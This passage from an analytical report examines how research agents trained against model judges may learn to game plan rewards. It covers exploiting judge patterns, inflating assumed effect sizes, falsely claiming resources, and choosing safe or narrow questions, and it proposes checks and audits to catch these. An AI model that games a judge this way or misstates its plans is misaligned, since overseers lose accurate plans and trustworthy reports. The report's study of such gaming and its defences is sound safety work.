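This comes to 2.0 when the judge accepts 20% of responses and about 0.7 when it accepts 65%. Those are roughly the early acceptance rates on hard and easy problems, respectively. An absurd answer that passes has more effect when most other attempts fail. The hard and easy problems also came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. If the result carries over to plans, developers should look most closely at research goals on which the starting model scores badly.

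Exposure predicts which pattern the model exploits first, but not which one it keeps exploiting. In six runs, the model later began exploiting a second pattern, which the judge always accepted more readily than the first. Once most responses use the first pattern, it no longer scores better than average, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can start to replace it.

All of this evidence comes from one small model that gave short maths answers over 300 training steps, with flaws that the researchers planted and already knew how to detect. The 12 successful predictions also involve only three starting versions of the model, so they are not fully independent. The false-positive rate alone was nearly as good as exposure at separating the patterns that the model exploited from those it didn't. Exposure was clearly better at predicting which pattern the model would exploit first,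 which is what a developer with a short list of checks needs to know.

### A forecast for plans

As a made-up example, suppose that an agent writes 256 plans in each training step. In 5% of them it justifies the sample size with an inflated effect size, and the judge accepts 60% of those plans. In another 1% it falsely claims a resource, such as access to a hospital's records, and the judge accepts 90% of those. The agent then gets about 256 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 7.7 rewards a step for plans with inflated effect sizes and 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.3 for plans with false resource claims. A developer who tested only the judge would fix the resource claims first because the judge accepts them more often, even though the agent gets over three times as many rewards from inflating effect sizes.

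Because the algorithm reinforces only above-average plans, a second calculation subtracts what the same number of average plans would have earned.

| | Inflated effect size | False resource claim |
|---|---|---|
| Share of plans with the flaw | 5% | 1% |
| Share of those that the judge accepts | 60% | 90% |
| Rewards per step | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Rewards above average, if the judge accepts 25% of all plans | +4.5 | +1.7 |
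| Rewards above average, if the judge accepts 65% of all plans | −0.6 | +0.6 |

With a strict judge, training makes both flaws more common, especially inflated effect sizes. With a lenient judge, plans with inflated effect sizes do slightly worse than the average plan, so training discourages them, but the false resource claim still becomes more common. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar in one run after they blocked the most common pattern. The judge accepted the replacement they expected only slightly more often than an average response, and that replacement never became common.

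Most plan scores are fractions of a rubric, so there may be no single moment at which the judge accepts a plan. The natural extension is to replace the acceptance rate with an average score:

expected gain = plans per step × share with the flaw × (average score of plans with the flaw − average score of all plans).

Lyu and colleagues didn't test this version. In their maths answers, one flaw could exclude another, since a response that consists of a lone brace can't also make a false claim of authority. A plan can easily contain both an inflated effect size and an imaginary dataset, so flaws in plans may accumulate instead of replacing one another.

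A developer could make the forecast as follows:

1. List the candidate flaws. Human habits belong on the list, and so do exploits from earlier training runs, such as the unfinished ideas that earned points in the experiment by Salimi and colleagues.
2. Sample plans from the starting model on the real training goals, and count each flaw with a check that doesn't rely on the judge. If 1% of plans contain a flaw, 300 plans give about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating how common it is takes more. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 responses for each set of problems, about 5% of what one training run produces.
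3. Plant each flaw in otherwise sound plans and see how the judge scores them. Use the model's own wording where possible, because the judges in the maths experiments sometimes treated different wordings of the same trick very differently.
4. Record the average score of all the sampled plans, calculate the expected gains, and write down the ranking before training starts.
5. Repeat the measurements after changing the judge, and at intervals during training, since the model's habits will have shifted.

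The third step has a good precedent in grant review. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) took six real proposals to a British funder, devised 42 ways to damage them, such as removing the justification for costs or compressing the timetable unrealistically, and checked whether model reviewers criticised the damage. Detection varied widely with the type of flaw, and every system tested largely missed flaws in clarity. Reviewing a proposal section by section worked best, while a panel of five simulated personalities did no better than a single reading. A developer forecasting the effects of a reward also needs to compare the scores of the damaged and undamaged versions, since a judge may mention a flaw and still give full marks.

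A judge's published precision can't replace this step. The 15% error rate of Salimi and colleagues' first judge is the share of its accepted ideas that were bad. Calculating exposure requires the share of bad ideas that the judge accepted, which was only about 4% based on the published numbers. Even that is an average over many kinds of bad idea, so the judge could still accept nearly every bad idea of one kind.

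### Why agents and applicants may go different ways

Human habits help predict an agent's behavior only to the extent that the agent picks them up or has its own reasons to develop them. The most direct route is imitation, because language models learn from human writing, and much of that writing oversells. In *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, 45% of researchers in Denmark and 56% of an international group admitted overselling results at least once in recent publications. Those figures are for finished papers, though. Complete grant proposals are mostly confidential, as Thorne and colleagues point out, so models have probably seen far fewer of them. The idea that a model starts out with applicants' habits is therefore a guess, which researchers can test by sampling the model's plans.

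The same literature may also affect the judge. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes, but does not test, the hypothesis that a reviewer trained on a literature with over 85% positive results may have a poor sense of what failure looks like. If this is right, optimism would be common in the plans and would look normal to the judge, raising both parts of exposure. The risk seems greatest when the planner and the judge are copies of the same model, as in the experiment by Goel and colleagues.

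Careers and scarce money explain a good deal of human gaming, and there is some direct evidence for this. *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) found that Dutch academics under more publication pressure were more likely to engage frequently in questionable practices, with an odds ratio of 1.22. In the Flemish survey, the link with lack of funding was weak, and it didn't hold for the people who lacked funding most often. Selection by the judge can have a similar effect on an agent, even though the agent has no contract to renew. Conix, De Block and Vaesen cite a study of German grant applications which found that, as success rates fell, applicants became more concerned to present their projects as certain to succeed. This resembles the finding that models exploit judges on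 hard problems, but the mechanisms differ, because applicants respond to their odds whereas the training algorithm gives more weight to rare rewards.

Agents get far more attempts than human applicants. The typical respondent to the Flemish survey had submitted six to ten applications in a decade, and 59% said that inaccurate reviews were fairly common. It is hard for applicants to learn what reviewers reward from so few decisions with so much noise. In one of the maths training runs, the same judge scored 76,800 responses. A trick that gives an applicant no visible advantage over a career could therefore still give a model a steady advantage over a training run. This is another reason not to be reassured by the lack of a link between questionable practices and success among humans.

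Agents are probably less likely than human applicants to learn habits that save effort. *Navigating the Science System* (Reyes Elizondo and Kaltenbrunner, 2024) analysed 30 focus groups with researchers in eight European countries, who repeatedly gave lack of time as a reason for cutting corners. One participant described taking the data management plans from the last six applications and changing some names. An agent has less reason to recycle a data management plan because it can write a new one in seconds. It also has less reason to keep a design simple, because adding detail takes it almost no effort and, if only the plan is rewarded, it may never have to carry the design out. This is inference, but it fits the needless complexity that experts found in the plans of Goel and colleagues' trained model.

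Fear of getting caught is likely to restrain an agent less than it restrains people. Gopalakrishna and colleagues found less misconduct among researchers who thought reviewers were likely to detect it, with an odds ratio of 0.62. This is an association between survey answers, so it doesn't prove that fear of detection reduces misconduct. Still, a researcher caught inventing a collaborator may lose much more than one grant, while an agent loses only the reward for that plan, since the judge scores the next plan with no record of the last.

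A developer can penalize false claims by subtracting points whenever the judge catches one, but this works best on flaws that the judge catches fairly often. In the invented example, with average acceptance at 25%, a penalty of about 0.9 would cancel the advantage of the inflated effect size, which the judge catches 40% of the time. The false resource claim, which the judge catches only 10% of the time, would need a penalty of 6.5. A penalty that large would do serious damage whenever the judge wrongly accused an honest plan.

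## Checking whether a plan overstates its statistical power

Instead of planning a larger sample, an agent can overstate power by assuming a larger effect, as in the earlier example of two groups of 64 people. A short formula shows how much a wrong guess about the effect matters.

### How the calculation works

Power depends on the size of the true effect, how much the outcome varies between people, the number of people, and the significance level, which sets how strong the evidence must be before researchers declare an effect. In a study that compares the average outcome in two groups of *n* people each, if Δ is the true difference between the averages and σ is the standard deviation within each group, the standardised effect is *d* = Δ ÷ σ.

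Chance makes the observed difference vary with a standard error of σ√(2 ÷ *n*). At the usual 5% level, a two-sided test counts a result as significant if the observed difference is more than about 1.96 standard errors from zero. That gives

power ≈ Φ(*d*√(*n* ÷ 2) − 1.96),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. Solving for *n* gives the sample that a plan needs:

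*n* ≈ 2(1.96 + *z*)² ÷ *d*²,

where *z* is 0.84 for 80% power, 1.28 for 90% and 1.64 for 95%.

With 64 people per group and a standardised effect of 0.5, the bracket in the first formula is 0.87 and the power is about 80%. If the true effect is 0.3, the bracket is −0.26 and the power is about 39%. Reaching 80% power for an effect of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group, so a plan that assumed 0.5 would have just over a third of the sample it needed.

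The assumed effect is the easiest input to manipulate. Convention fixes the significance level, and earlier data usually give some idea of the variation, but the effect is what the study is supposed to find out. *New guidance to improve sample size calculations for trials*, a commentary for medical statisticians, calls it the hardest input to determine and notes that halving it quadruples the required sample. In *Delta inflation*, Aberegg, Richards and O'Brien (2010) give the example of a trial of a treatment meant to reduce a 50% death rate. If the assumed reduction is 10 percentage points, the trial needs 1,076 patients for 90% power. Accepting 80% power lowers that to 816, while keeping 90% power but assuming a 15-point reduction lowers it to 480.

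### What a power requirement changes

Journals that publish registered reports set a minimum for statistical power to avoid becoming a "dumping ground" for null results from studies too small to mean much. The minimum is 90% or more, or 80% in some cases, according to *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2017). *Nature Human Behaviour* asks for 95%, according to *Sample size planning for complex study designs* (Zimmer, Henninger and Debelak, 2023).

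Requiring higher power doesn't guarantee a larger study. An honest researcher who assumes an effect of 0.5 needs 64 people per group for 80% power and about 105 for 95%. A researcher who can't afford 105 can reach 95% on paper with 64 by raising the assumed effect to 0.64. This saves more money as the required power increases.

The best evidence on the effect of such requirements comes from *Recommendations in pre-registrations and internal review board proposals promote formal power analyses* (Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2020), which compared 53 preregistrations written on a template that gave no advice on sample size with 207 documents whose forms recommended a power analysis. Researchers based the sample size on a power analysis in 45% of the first group and 72% of the second. But the median planned sample was 126 without the recommendation and 90.5 with it, which does not support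 the prediction that the recommendation would increase sample sizes.

The two groups were different researchers planning different studies, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the form. The second group also mixed 52 preregistrations with 155 proposals to a university ethics board, and most of the increase came from the ethics proposals. Among the preregistrations that recommended a power analysis, 54% used one, compared with 79% of the ethics proposals. The ethics board's review form included a specific question about whether the proposal contained a substantiated power analysis. If that question explains the difference, a rubric item on power analysis will reliably produce power analyses, but not necessarily larger studies.

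Only 34 of the 174 analyses (20%) included enough information to be reproduced, and 45% gave no source for the effect size. Bakker and colleagues recalculated those 34 and got the stated sample size for 33, so the weaknesses were in the inputs rather than the arithmetic. In five of the 13 complete preregistrations, the calculation was for a different test from the one the researchers planned to use on their main hypothesis.

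By contrast, an older study by Maddock and Rossi, cited by Bakker and colleagues, found that US federally funded studies had higher power to detect small and medium effects than studies without outside funding. Federal funders required a power analysis with the application, but they also paid for larger samples. That money may explain the higher power, and a reward based only on the plan requires the analysis without paying for a larger sample.

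### Assumed and observed effects in clinical trials

Clinical trial protocols state the effect that researchers assumed, and the trials usually report the observed effect, so readers can compare the two.

| Trials | Assumed effect | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
| 38 critical-care trials, 1999–2009 | Mean cut in deaths of 10.1 percentage points | 1.4 points |
| 263 cardiovascular trials, 2010–2019 | Median risk ratio of 0.72 | 0.91 |
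| 50 trials approved by a Dutch ethics committee, 2015–2018 | Median standardised effect of 0.60 | 0.43 |

The first row comes from Aberegg and colleagues, who called the pattern "delta inflation" after the statistician's symbol for a difference. The second comes from *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials* (Olivier, Struß and colleagues, 2024), which found that 82% of trials had overestimated the effect. The third comes from *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism in sample size* (Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers, 2025), which found that 80% had. *Estimates of the mean difference in orthopaedic randomized trials* adds 113 trials in which the typical observed effect was 41% of the assumed one. In malaria trials, *A systematic review of sample size estimation accuracy on power* found only a weak correlation between assumed and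 observed effects, so the assumptions were little help in predicting which treatments would work best.

A trial designed for 80% power at an effect of 0.60 has only about 52% power if the true effect is 0.43.

Gaming doesn't explain all of this gap. Some researchers set the assumed effect to the smallest difference that would matter to patients rather than the difference they expect, although only 7% of the cardiovascular trials gave that justification. Many treatments also don't work, and their trials will fall short of any assumed benefit. Olivier and colleagues consider some overestimation inevitable because nobody runs a trial to show superiority without assuming a benefit.

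Researchers may also start with the number of patients they can afford to enrol, then calculate the effect they must assume for that number to be sufficient. Schulz and Grimes named this the "sample size samba" in 2005. Aberegg and colleagues also describe the practice, but say their data can't separate it from ordinary optimism. The trials show how much the assumed effects exceed the results, but not how often a budget was the reason.

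The ethics committee in the Dutch study rarely dealt with the problem. It commented on the sample size calculation in nine of 50 protocols, mostly about errors or missing information. Only three comments asked researchers to justify the inputs, even though 23 protocols didn't explain the assumed effect. Review reduced the overestimation in one trial, by correcting a calculation error. This was a single committee, but a judge that checks only the arithmetic would also miss unjustified inputs.

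### What language models do with sample sizes

Models are fairly good at calculating sample sizes. *ChatGPT's performance in sample size estimation* (Sebo and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 24 textbook problems that supplied all the inputs. The average error was 3–5%, and the models underestimated the required sample more often than they overestimated it. *ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians* describes a survival trial for which ChatGPT made the same mistake in the formula in every session. Models have improved a lot since then, and current agents can run statistical software.

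Software can already help people calculate sample sizes correctly. In *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) randomised 36 participants to use either PowerGPT, which connects a language model to statistical software, or textbooks, ordinary software and web searches. The PowerGPT group got 94.1% of its completed sample sizes right, compared with 55.4% for the other group. PowerGPT also suggests an effect size when a user can't name one, but the trial scored only the calculations, so it doesn't show whether those suggestions are realistic.

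Models do much worse when they have to supply the missing inputs. In *TRIALPANORAMA* (2025), five models estimated the sample sizes of real trials from the condition, treatment and outcomes. The best came within 20% of the real figure only 25.2% of the time. Even a perfect score would show only that a model could reproduce human choices, including inflated ones. *TrialDesignBench* (2026) tested how well more recent models could choose designs, rather than assess power, for 617 early cancer trials that look for a suitable dose. No model matched the reference designs, and inferring features that the trial records left out was again a major difficulty.

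None of these studies rewarded a model for claiming high power, so there is no direct measurement of whether training makes models inflate effect sizes.

### Seeds, test items and machine-learning plans

Most research agents plan machine-learning experiments, where a small sample often means a single run. Results vary with the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the order of the training data. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that underpowered protocols, single seeds and comparisons without variance estimates are widespread in studies by agents, and that few agents check their own designs for these problems.

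Human researchers in the field also often skip repeated runs because they are expensive. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) gives no error bars, explaining that repeating full training runs is unaffordable and that leaving out error bars is common. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses one long run for each agent and task in its main results, and repeats runs on only six benchmarks. Both papers disclose this, and a plan that openly relies on single runs doesn't overstate its statistical power unless it claims that one run can settle a small difference.

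The calculation needs some care because there are several sources of variation. Suppose that researchers compare two models on *M* test items, with *K* runs of each model on each item. The variance of the measured gap is roughly

ω² ÷ *M* + (σ₁² + σ₂²) ÷ (*M* × *K*),

where ω² is how much the true gap varies from item to item and σ₁² and σ₂² are how much each model's score varies between runs on the same item. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) uses these quantities to decide how many seeds a comparison of game-playing models needs, with opponents in place of test items.

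More seeds shrink only the second term. With eight opponents, ω = 0.2 and both σs equal to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest gap the study can detect with 80% power falls from about 0.46 with one seed to 0.24 with ten. With 100 seeds it is still 0.20, and adding more can't lower it much further. Having only eight opponents may therefore limit a plan's power even if it uses 100 seeds.

A plan can also overstate its power by ignoring variation between training runs. If each method involves training a model, 10,000 test items measure one trained model very precisely but give no information about how another training run would turn out. Power calculated from the test items alone can be nearly 100%, while the real uncertainty comes from using a single training seed.

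Machine learning has one advantage over medicine in that reviewers can often measure the variance with little compute before approving the plan. Running the baseline several times gives a figure that the agent didn't choose.

### Recomputing from the stated inputs

The easiest check is to repeat the calculation in code. For this, the plan has to state the main outcome, the statistical test, the assumed difference and standard deviation, the significance level, whether the test is one-sided or two-sided, the target power and the expected dropout. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline for trial protocols, asks for a complete description of this kind so that readers can assess the power. For designs too complex for a formula, Zimmer and colleagues describe simulating the study many times and counting how often the result is significant.

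This check catches missing inputs, wrong arithmetic and calculations for the wrong test. The 33 correct recalculations out of 34 suggest that it won't catch many inflated effects. An agent can also pass by changing another input. In the worked example, switching to a one-sided test cuts the required sample from 64 people per group to about 50, and so does assuming a standard deviation about 11% smaller. In a simulation, the agent can hide such choices in the code. The person building the reward should therefore set the significance level and the type of test, and write the simulation or at least its assumptions.

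### Taking the effect size from somewhere else

The next check is to replace the agent's effect size with an independent one and recompute the power. The independent effect size could come from a meta-analysis corrected for publication bias, a pilot that someone else ran, or a model that wasn't given the agent's estimate.

Asking the agent to cite a source is a much weaker check. Cardiovascular trials that stated a justification for their effect sizes had less accurate ones, although Olivier and colleagues doubt that this is causal. Published effects tend to be too large because studies that found little are less likely to be published. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* warns that planning from a single published study can be far too optimistic, yet in the study by Bakker and colleagues, 43% of the power analyses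 written on the more detailed template relied on one. An agent can search hundreds of papers for the largest effect, or define its outcome so narrowly that only one favorable study seems relevant. The judge should choose the source from the research question alone, before reading the agent's justification. If the judge and agent are copies of the same model, both may still overestimate the effect in the same way.

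A better rubric item might ask for the smallest effect that the agent's sample can detect with 80% power, instead of an expected effect. With *n* people per group, that is 2.80 × √(2 ÷ *n*) standard deviations, or about 0.5 for 64 people per group. Whoever set the research goal would then decide whether that is small enough to be useful. The agent would no longer choose the expected effect, which is the most flexible input, but this only helps if the agent doesn't also define what counts as useful.

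Some registered-report journals also let researchers plan a study without a fixed sample size. The researchers commit to collecting data until the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, passes a threshold such as 3 or 6. They still have to specify what effects their hypothesis predicts, and an agent could manipulate that too.

### Averaging over plausible effects

A single independent estimate of the effect can be wrong, so the judge should calculate power for several plausible effects and average the results. For example, if earlier work makes standardised effects of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 equally plausible, the judge should average the power calculated for each of the four.

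| True effect | Power with 64 per group | Power with 175 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 46% |
| 0.3 | 39% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 61% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 80% | over 99% |
| Average | 50% | 80% |

The plan with 64 people per group reaches 80% power only at the most favorable effect size. An agent that chooses the range of effect sizes can hide this by including larger effects. Extending the range to 0.8 raises the same study's average power from 50% to 70%. The judge should set the range and also check power for the smallest effect worth finding, because average power can be high even when the chance of detecting that effect is low.

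### Looking for claims just above the threshold

The remaining checks need many plans. If a rubric requires 80% power and most of an agent's plans claim 80% or 81%, that is weak evidence by itself that the agent is adjusting its assumptions to pass, because honest researchers also choose the smallest sample that meets the requirement. Of the 148 human power analyses that stated a target, 66% gave exactly 80%.

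A more informative check is to vary the required power and see what else in the plan changes. A developer could give copies of the agent the same research goals, with a required power of 80% for some and 90% for others. An agent that plans honestly should keep its assumed effect and increase its sample by about 34%, while one that works backwards will keep its sample and increase its assumed effect by about 16%. Varying the budget is an even simpler check, because the money available shouldn't change how well a treatment is expected to work. Both checks are proposals, not established methods, but they test directly for the sample size samba, which the clinical-trial data can't do.

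An agent can defeat a simple search for bunching by claiming 83% or 86% power. The comparison between copies is harder to defeat because the agent sees only one copy at a time, but it could still pass by assuming the same inflated effect size regardless of the budget or threshold.

### Comparing claimed and observed effects

Consistent inflation of claimed effects can be detected only by running the studies. An execution audit runs a random sample of accepted plans and compares each claimed effect with the observed one. If the claims are honest forecasts, the observed effects should match them on average.

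A single study is weak evidence of whether a plan overstated its effect. In a study with 80% power at the claimed effect, the standard error is about 36% of that effect, so even if the true effect is the claimed 0.5, the study could easily observe 0.2 or 0.8. Over 50 studies, the standard error of the average ratio between observed and claimed effects falls to about 5 percentage points, before allowing for real differences between studies. That is precise enough to detect inflation as large as that found in the clinical trials.

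The sample has to include failed and unfinished studies. In the critical-care trials, the average gap between the assumed and observed effects was 0.9 points for the seven with significant benefits and 10.5 for the rest. An agent that abandons unpromising studies could therefore look well calibrated. If the comparison affects the reward, the agent also has a reason to manipulate results until they match its claims, which is the problem a plan-only reward was meant to remove. Someone other than the agent should therefore run the audited studies. Plans should also label each effect as a forecast or as the smallest effect of interest. Otherwise, the agent can explain away any shortfall afterwards.

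### How likely agents are to overstate power

Agents will probably learn to inflate the assumed effect size when they choose it themselves, the rubric sets a minimum for power and the plan has a limited budget. The change takes only a few words, reads like ordinary scientific writing and is seldom questioned by human reviewers, so it is likely to come up often in training. This forecast is based on human habits and the structure of the reward, since nobody has yet measured the behavior in training.

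A human researcher has to pay for 175 people per group, but an agent that never runs the study has no budget to stay within and can simply write the larger number. It doesn't need to inflate the effect, and its plan may instead call for a sample that nobody can recruit. In machine learning, where training runs are expensive, plans are more likely to use too few seeds. Arithmetic errors should become rare in either case, so a judge that finds every calculation correct has learned little about whether the studies are large enough.

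## Checking whether a plan asks a safe or trivial question

A study can have plenty of statistical power and still waste money if everyone already knows the answer. A power requirement can even encourage such studies, because large effects are the easiest to detect. An agent that chooses its own question can easily meet the requirement by testing a large effect that is already well documented.

### Whose beliefs count

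Gross and Bergstrom (2021), in *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research*, assume that a study is valuable if it changes what scientists believe. Nobody knows the outcome in advance, so the expected value is an average over the possible outcomes:

value of a study = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the change in belief it causes).

Scientists disagree, so the answer depends on whose probabilities and changes in belief go into the formula. Gross and Bergstrom imagine a field where 70% of researchers are sure there is no life on Mars and 30% are equally sure there is. If an experiment settled the question, researchers who had to change their minds would value the result at 1, and the rest would value it at 0.

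| What the investigator wants | Whose probabilities count | Whose beliefs would change | Value of the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| To satisfy her own curiosity | Her own | Her own | 0 |
| To publish the result | Her own | Her peers' | 0.3 if she is sure there is no life, 0.7 if she is sure there is |
| A grant from reviewers who care what they would learn themselves | The reviewers' | The reviewers' own | 0 |
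| A grant from reviewers who care what the field would learn | The reviewers' | The field's | 0.42 |

The last figure is the average of the reviewers' estimates. The 70% of reviewers who expect no life think that 30% of the field will learn something, and the other 30% think that 70% will, which gives 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42.

If reviewers will judge an investigator's finished work, she can pick a claim that she has good reason to believe but they think is false, and expect to surprise them. If they review her plan instead, they use their own probabilities and don't expect to be surprised.

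A simple case shows how much this matters. Suppose an experiment will settle whether a claim is true. The investigator gives the claim a probability *p*, and every reviewer gives it a probability *r*. If the value of a result is the reduction in a reviewer's squared error, a reviewer gains (1 − *r*)² if the claim turns out true and *r*² if it turns out false. The expected values are then

reviewing the results, as the investigator sees it: *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

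reviewing the plan, as the reviewers see it: *r*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)*r*² = *r*(1 − *r*).

If the investigator is 90% confident in a claim that reviewers think only 20% likely, the study is worth 0.58 by the first formula and 0.16 by the second, which doesn't include her own belief, *p*. A question on which reviewers are evenly split is worth 0.25 by both. She should therefore choose the unpopular claim if reviewers will see results, and the evenly balanced question if they will see only a plan.

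A "safe" question here is one that doesn't bet against reviewers' opinions. The value *r*(1 − *r*) is highest when reviewers are undecided and falls to zero when they are certain, so reviewers who followed this model would reject such bets, but they would never approve a trivial question either. The registered reports in psychology fit the model fairly well, since just over half failed to confirm their first hypothesis, as one would expect if reviewers favored open questions. Gross and Bergstrom expect registered reports to attract more cautious studies than ordinary articles, but they don't conclude that the format is worse overall.

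### One judge instead of a community

In the model, scientists update their beliefs rationally, agree on how to interpret the evidence, and know roughly what their peers believe. All questions are equally important, and each choice of question is a one-off. Several of these assumptions fail when an agent trains against one fixed judge.

The agent makes this choice thousands of times rather than once, and the same judge scores it each time. That judge also replaces a community of reviewers with different beliefs, so a study that would resolve a real controversy gets credit only if the judge has information about the controversy and instructions to consider it. The agent can also influence the judge's assessment by presenting a settled matter as an open one in the background section, which the agent writes.

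The most important difference between a rubric judge and the model's idealised reviewers is that the judge may not estimate how much a result would change beliefs. If its ten items cover only controls, sample size and analysis, a well-designed test of something everybody knows can get full marks. Trivial questions are therefore a bigger danger with a rubric.

An agent with good reason to expect a surprising result gets no reward for that unless it can convince the judge in its plan.

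Rewarding results instead of plans doesn't necessarily make researchers bolder. *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2023) considers projects whose effort and risk nobody can observe. A failed project may be the result of a bold choice or of too little effort, so incentives for effort conflict with incentives for risk, as Research Information's *Why do researchers often prefer safe over risky projects?* explains.

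### How human reviewers treat risk

*Peer review* (Gallo and Schmaling, 2022) reports an experiment in which 605 experienced reviewers of biomedical grants each scored two short summaries of invented proposals. One had no weaknesses. The other had a moderate risk in the method, the lead investigator or both, but was written to be just as innovative and significant. Reviewers gave the risky proposal a worse score 79% of the time when the risk was in the method, 65% when it was in the investigator, and 88% when it was in both. Innovation and significance also had less effect on the overall score when a proposal contained risks.

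Some of this penalty was reasonable. In the risky method, for example, a bad result in the first stage would have made the later stages impossible. But the summaries described the risks in detail and the benefits only vaguely, which Gallo and Schmaling suggest may have given the risks more weight. If a judge responds the same way, an agent could raise its score by leaving out a specific risk that an honest plan would mention.

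Real funding decisions show the same pattern. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied more than 100,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that riskier ones were renewed much less often, by all four measures of risk. But reviewers of a renewal can see how the first grant turned out, so they aren't judging only the plan. Azoulay, writing for Brookings (2023), proposed checking whether reviewers also penalize risk in first applications.

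There is also a little evidence that having to write a proposal narrows research. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* (Franssen, Scholten and colleagues, 2018) compared three prizes with five project grants in leading Dutch research groups. The prizes required no proposal, and researchers used the money to depart further from standard topics and methods than they did with grants. The study covered only eight cases, and the difference could also come from who wins prizes.

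Scientists, however, seem to want funders to take more risks. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) had 313 NIH-funded researchers rank proposals after seeing 30 invented review scores for each. NIH mostly funds by average score. The researchers also cared about the average, but they preferred proposals on which reviewers disagreed. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower, on a nine-point scale, for each extra point of variance. This preference was stronger for proposals close to their own field.

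This preference was modest. Raising the average score by one standard deviation made a proposal 18 percentage points more likely to be chosen, while the same increase in variance added only 1.8 points. In a second experiment with 250 other researchers, those who had to cut a project tended to cut one that reviewers disagreed about. Of the scientists contacted, 9.2% completed either experiment, and no real money was at stake.

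The two experiments don't contradict each other. Gallo and Schmaling's reviewers read about specific weaknesses, while Carson and colleagues' participants mainly saw scores. People may tolerate disagreement among other reviewers and still mark down a proposal for a flaw they can see themselves.

Averaging the scores of several judges follows the NIH rule. A developer could add a bonus of 0.1 times the variance of the scores to match the scientists' preferences. A plan that two judges score at 4.8 and 8.8 would then get 6.8 + 0.4 = 7.2, more than a plan that both score at 7. But an agent could also get the bonus by writing ambiguous plans that judges interpret differently. It seems safer to leave disagreement out of the reward and have a person review the plans that judges disagree about.

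### Narrow questions that look new

Language models already tend to propose similar kinds of research. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), Chen, Zhao and Cohan gave nine models the titles and abstracts of the earlier work behind each of 11,683 papers in machine learning and natural science. They asked for a new idea each time and compared the results with what the human researchers had done.

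| | Human papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated by connecting separate lines of work | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Main method combines or unifies existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |

Connecting two fields can be excellent research, so this isn't evidence that the ideas were trivial. The human ideas also came from thousands of different teams and had all passed peer review. The prompt may have contributed too, because it told models to look for gaps across the papers, although Chen and colleagues report that other prompts gave similar results. Extra reasoning strengthened this tendency in both models they tested, and in one it raised the share of ideas about connecting separate work from 49.7% to 71.1%.

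These models hadn't been trained on plan scores, so the figures describe tendencies that an agent could have before training starts. Whether training strengthens those tendencies depends on the judge, and model judges appear to favor this sort of question more than experts do. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed the research questions behind 746 computer science papers and had models propose alternatives from the same background. Two experts and two model judges then compared 50 pairs of questions and chose the less obvious one in each.

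| Who judged | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the human researchers' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts said many of the model's questions were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers. When asked directly which question was less tied to its sources, the same model judges chose the human researchers' question 82% and 90% of the time. So the judges could detect narrowness, but they didn't count it against a question when judging how obvious it was.

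Sinhahajari and colleagues also argue that narrowness closely tracks the experts' judgments, but the evidence is weak. The judges' choices on narrowness matched the first expert's on obviousness for 72% and 76% of pairs. Because the judges and this expert all picked the human question most of the time, chance alone would give roughly 66% and 71%. Agreement with the second expert was slightly below chance, and the experts agreed with each other on only 60% of pairs.

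In another test, the group changed the prompt so that Gemini-3.1-Pro proposed broader questions. The same model, acting as judge, then gave those questions lower scores for originality and non-obviousness. An agent trained on such a judge's scores would have an incentive to go back to narrow questions. A separate rubric item on narrowness could counteract this, provided people check that it agrees with expert opinion.

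### Safe ideas under a reward for real results

An agent can play safe even when its reward doesn't depend on the plan alone. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turned a model's ideas into code, ran the experiments and used the measured performance as the reward. Ideas that failed to run got 0. They used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model on two problems, training a small language model from scratch and improving a model's mathematical reasoning.

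The average reward rose on both problems. On the reasoning problem, average accuracy rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds, counting failures as zero, but the best idea in each round did not clearly improve. On the other problem, 51 of the first 128 ideas were versions of two simple changes, replacing one standard layer with another or averaging saved copies of the model, and this rose to 119 of 128 by the end.

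The likely reason is that failed runs score zero. Ideas that followed longer reasoning ran successfully less often, and Si and colleagues suggest that they were more complex. A simple change that reliably runs and helps a little gets a higher average reward than an ambitious one that usually crashes. The group tried rewarding longer reasoning, penalising similar ideas and showing the model its earlier attempts, but stopped these trials early after seeing no clear gains.

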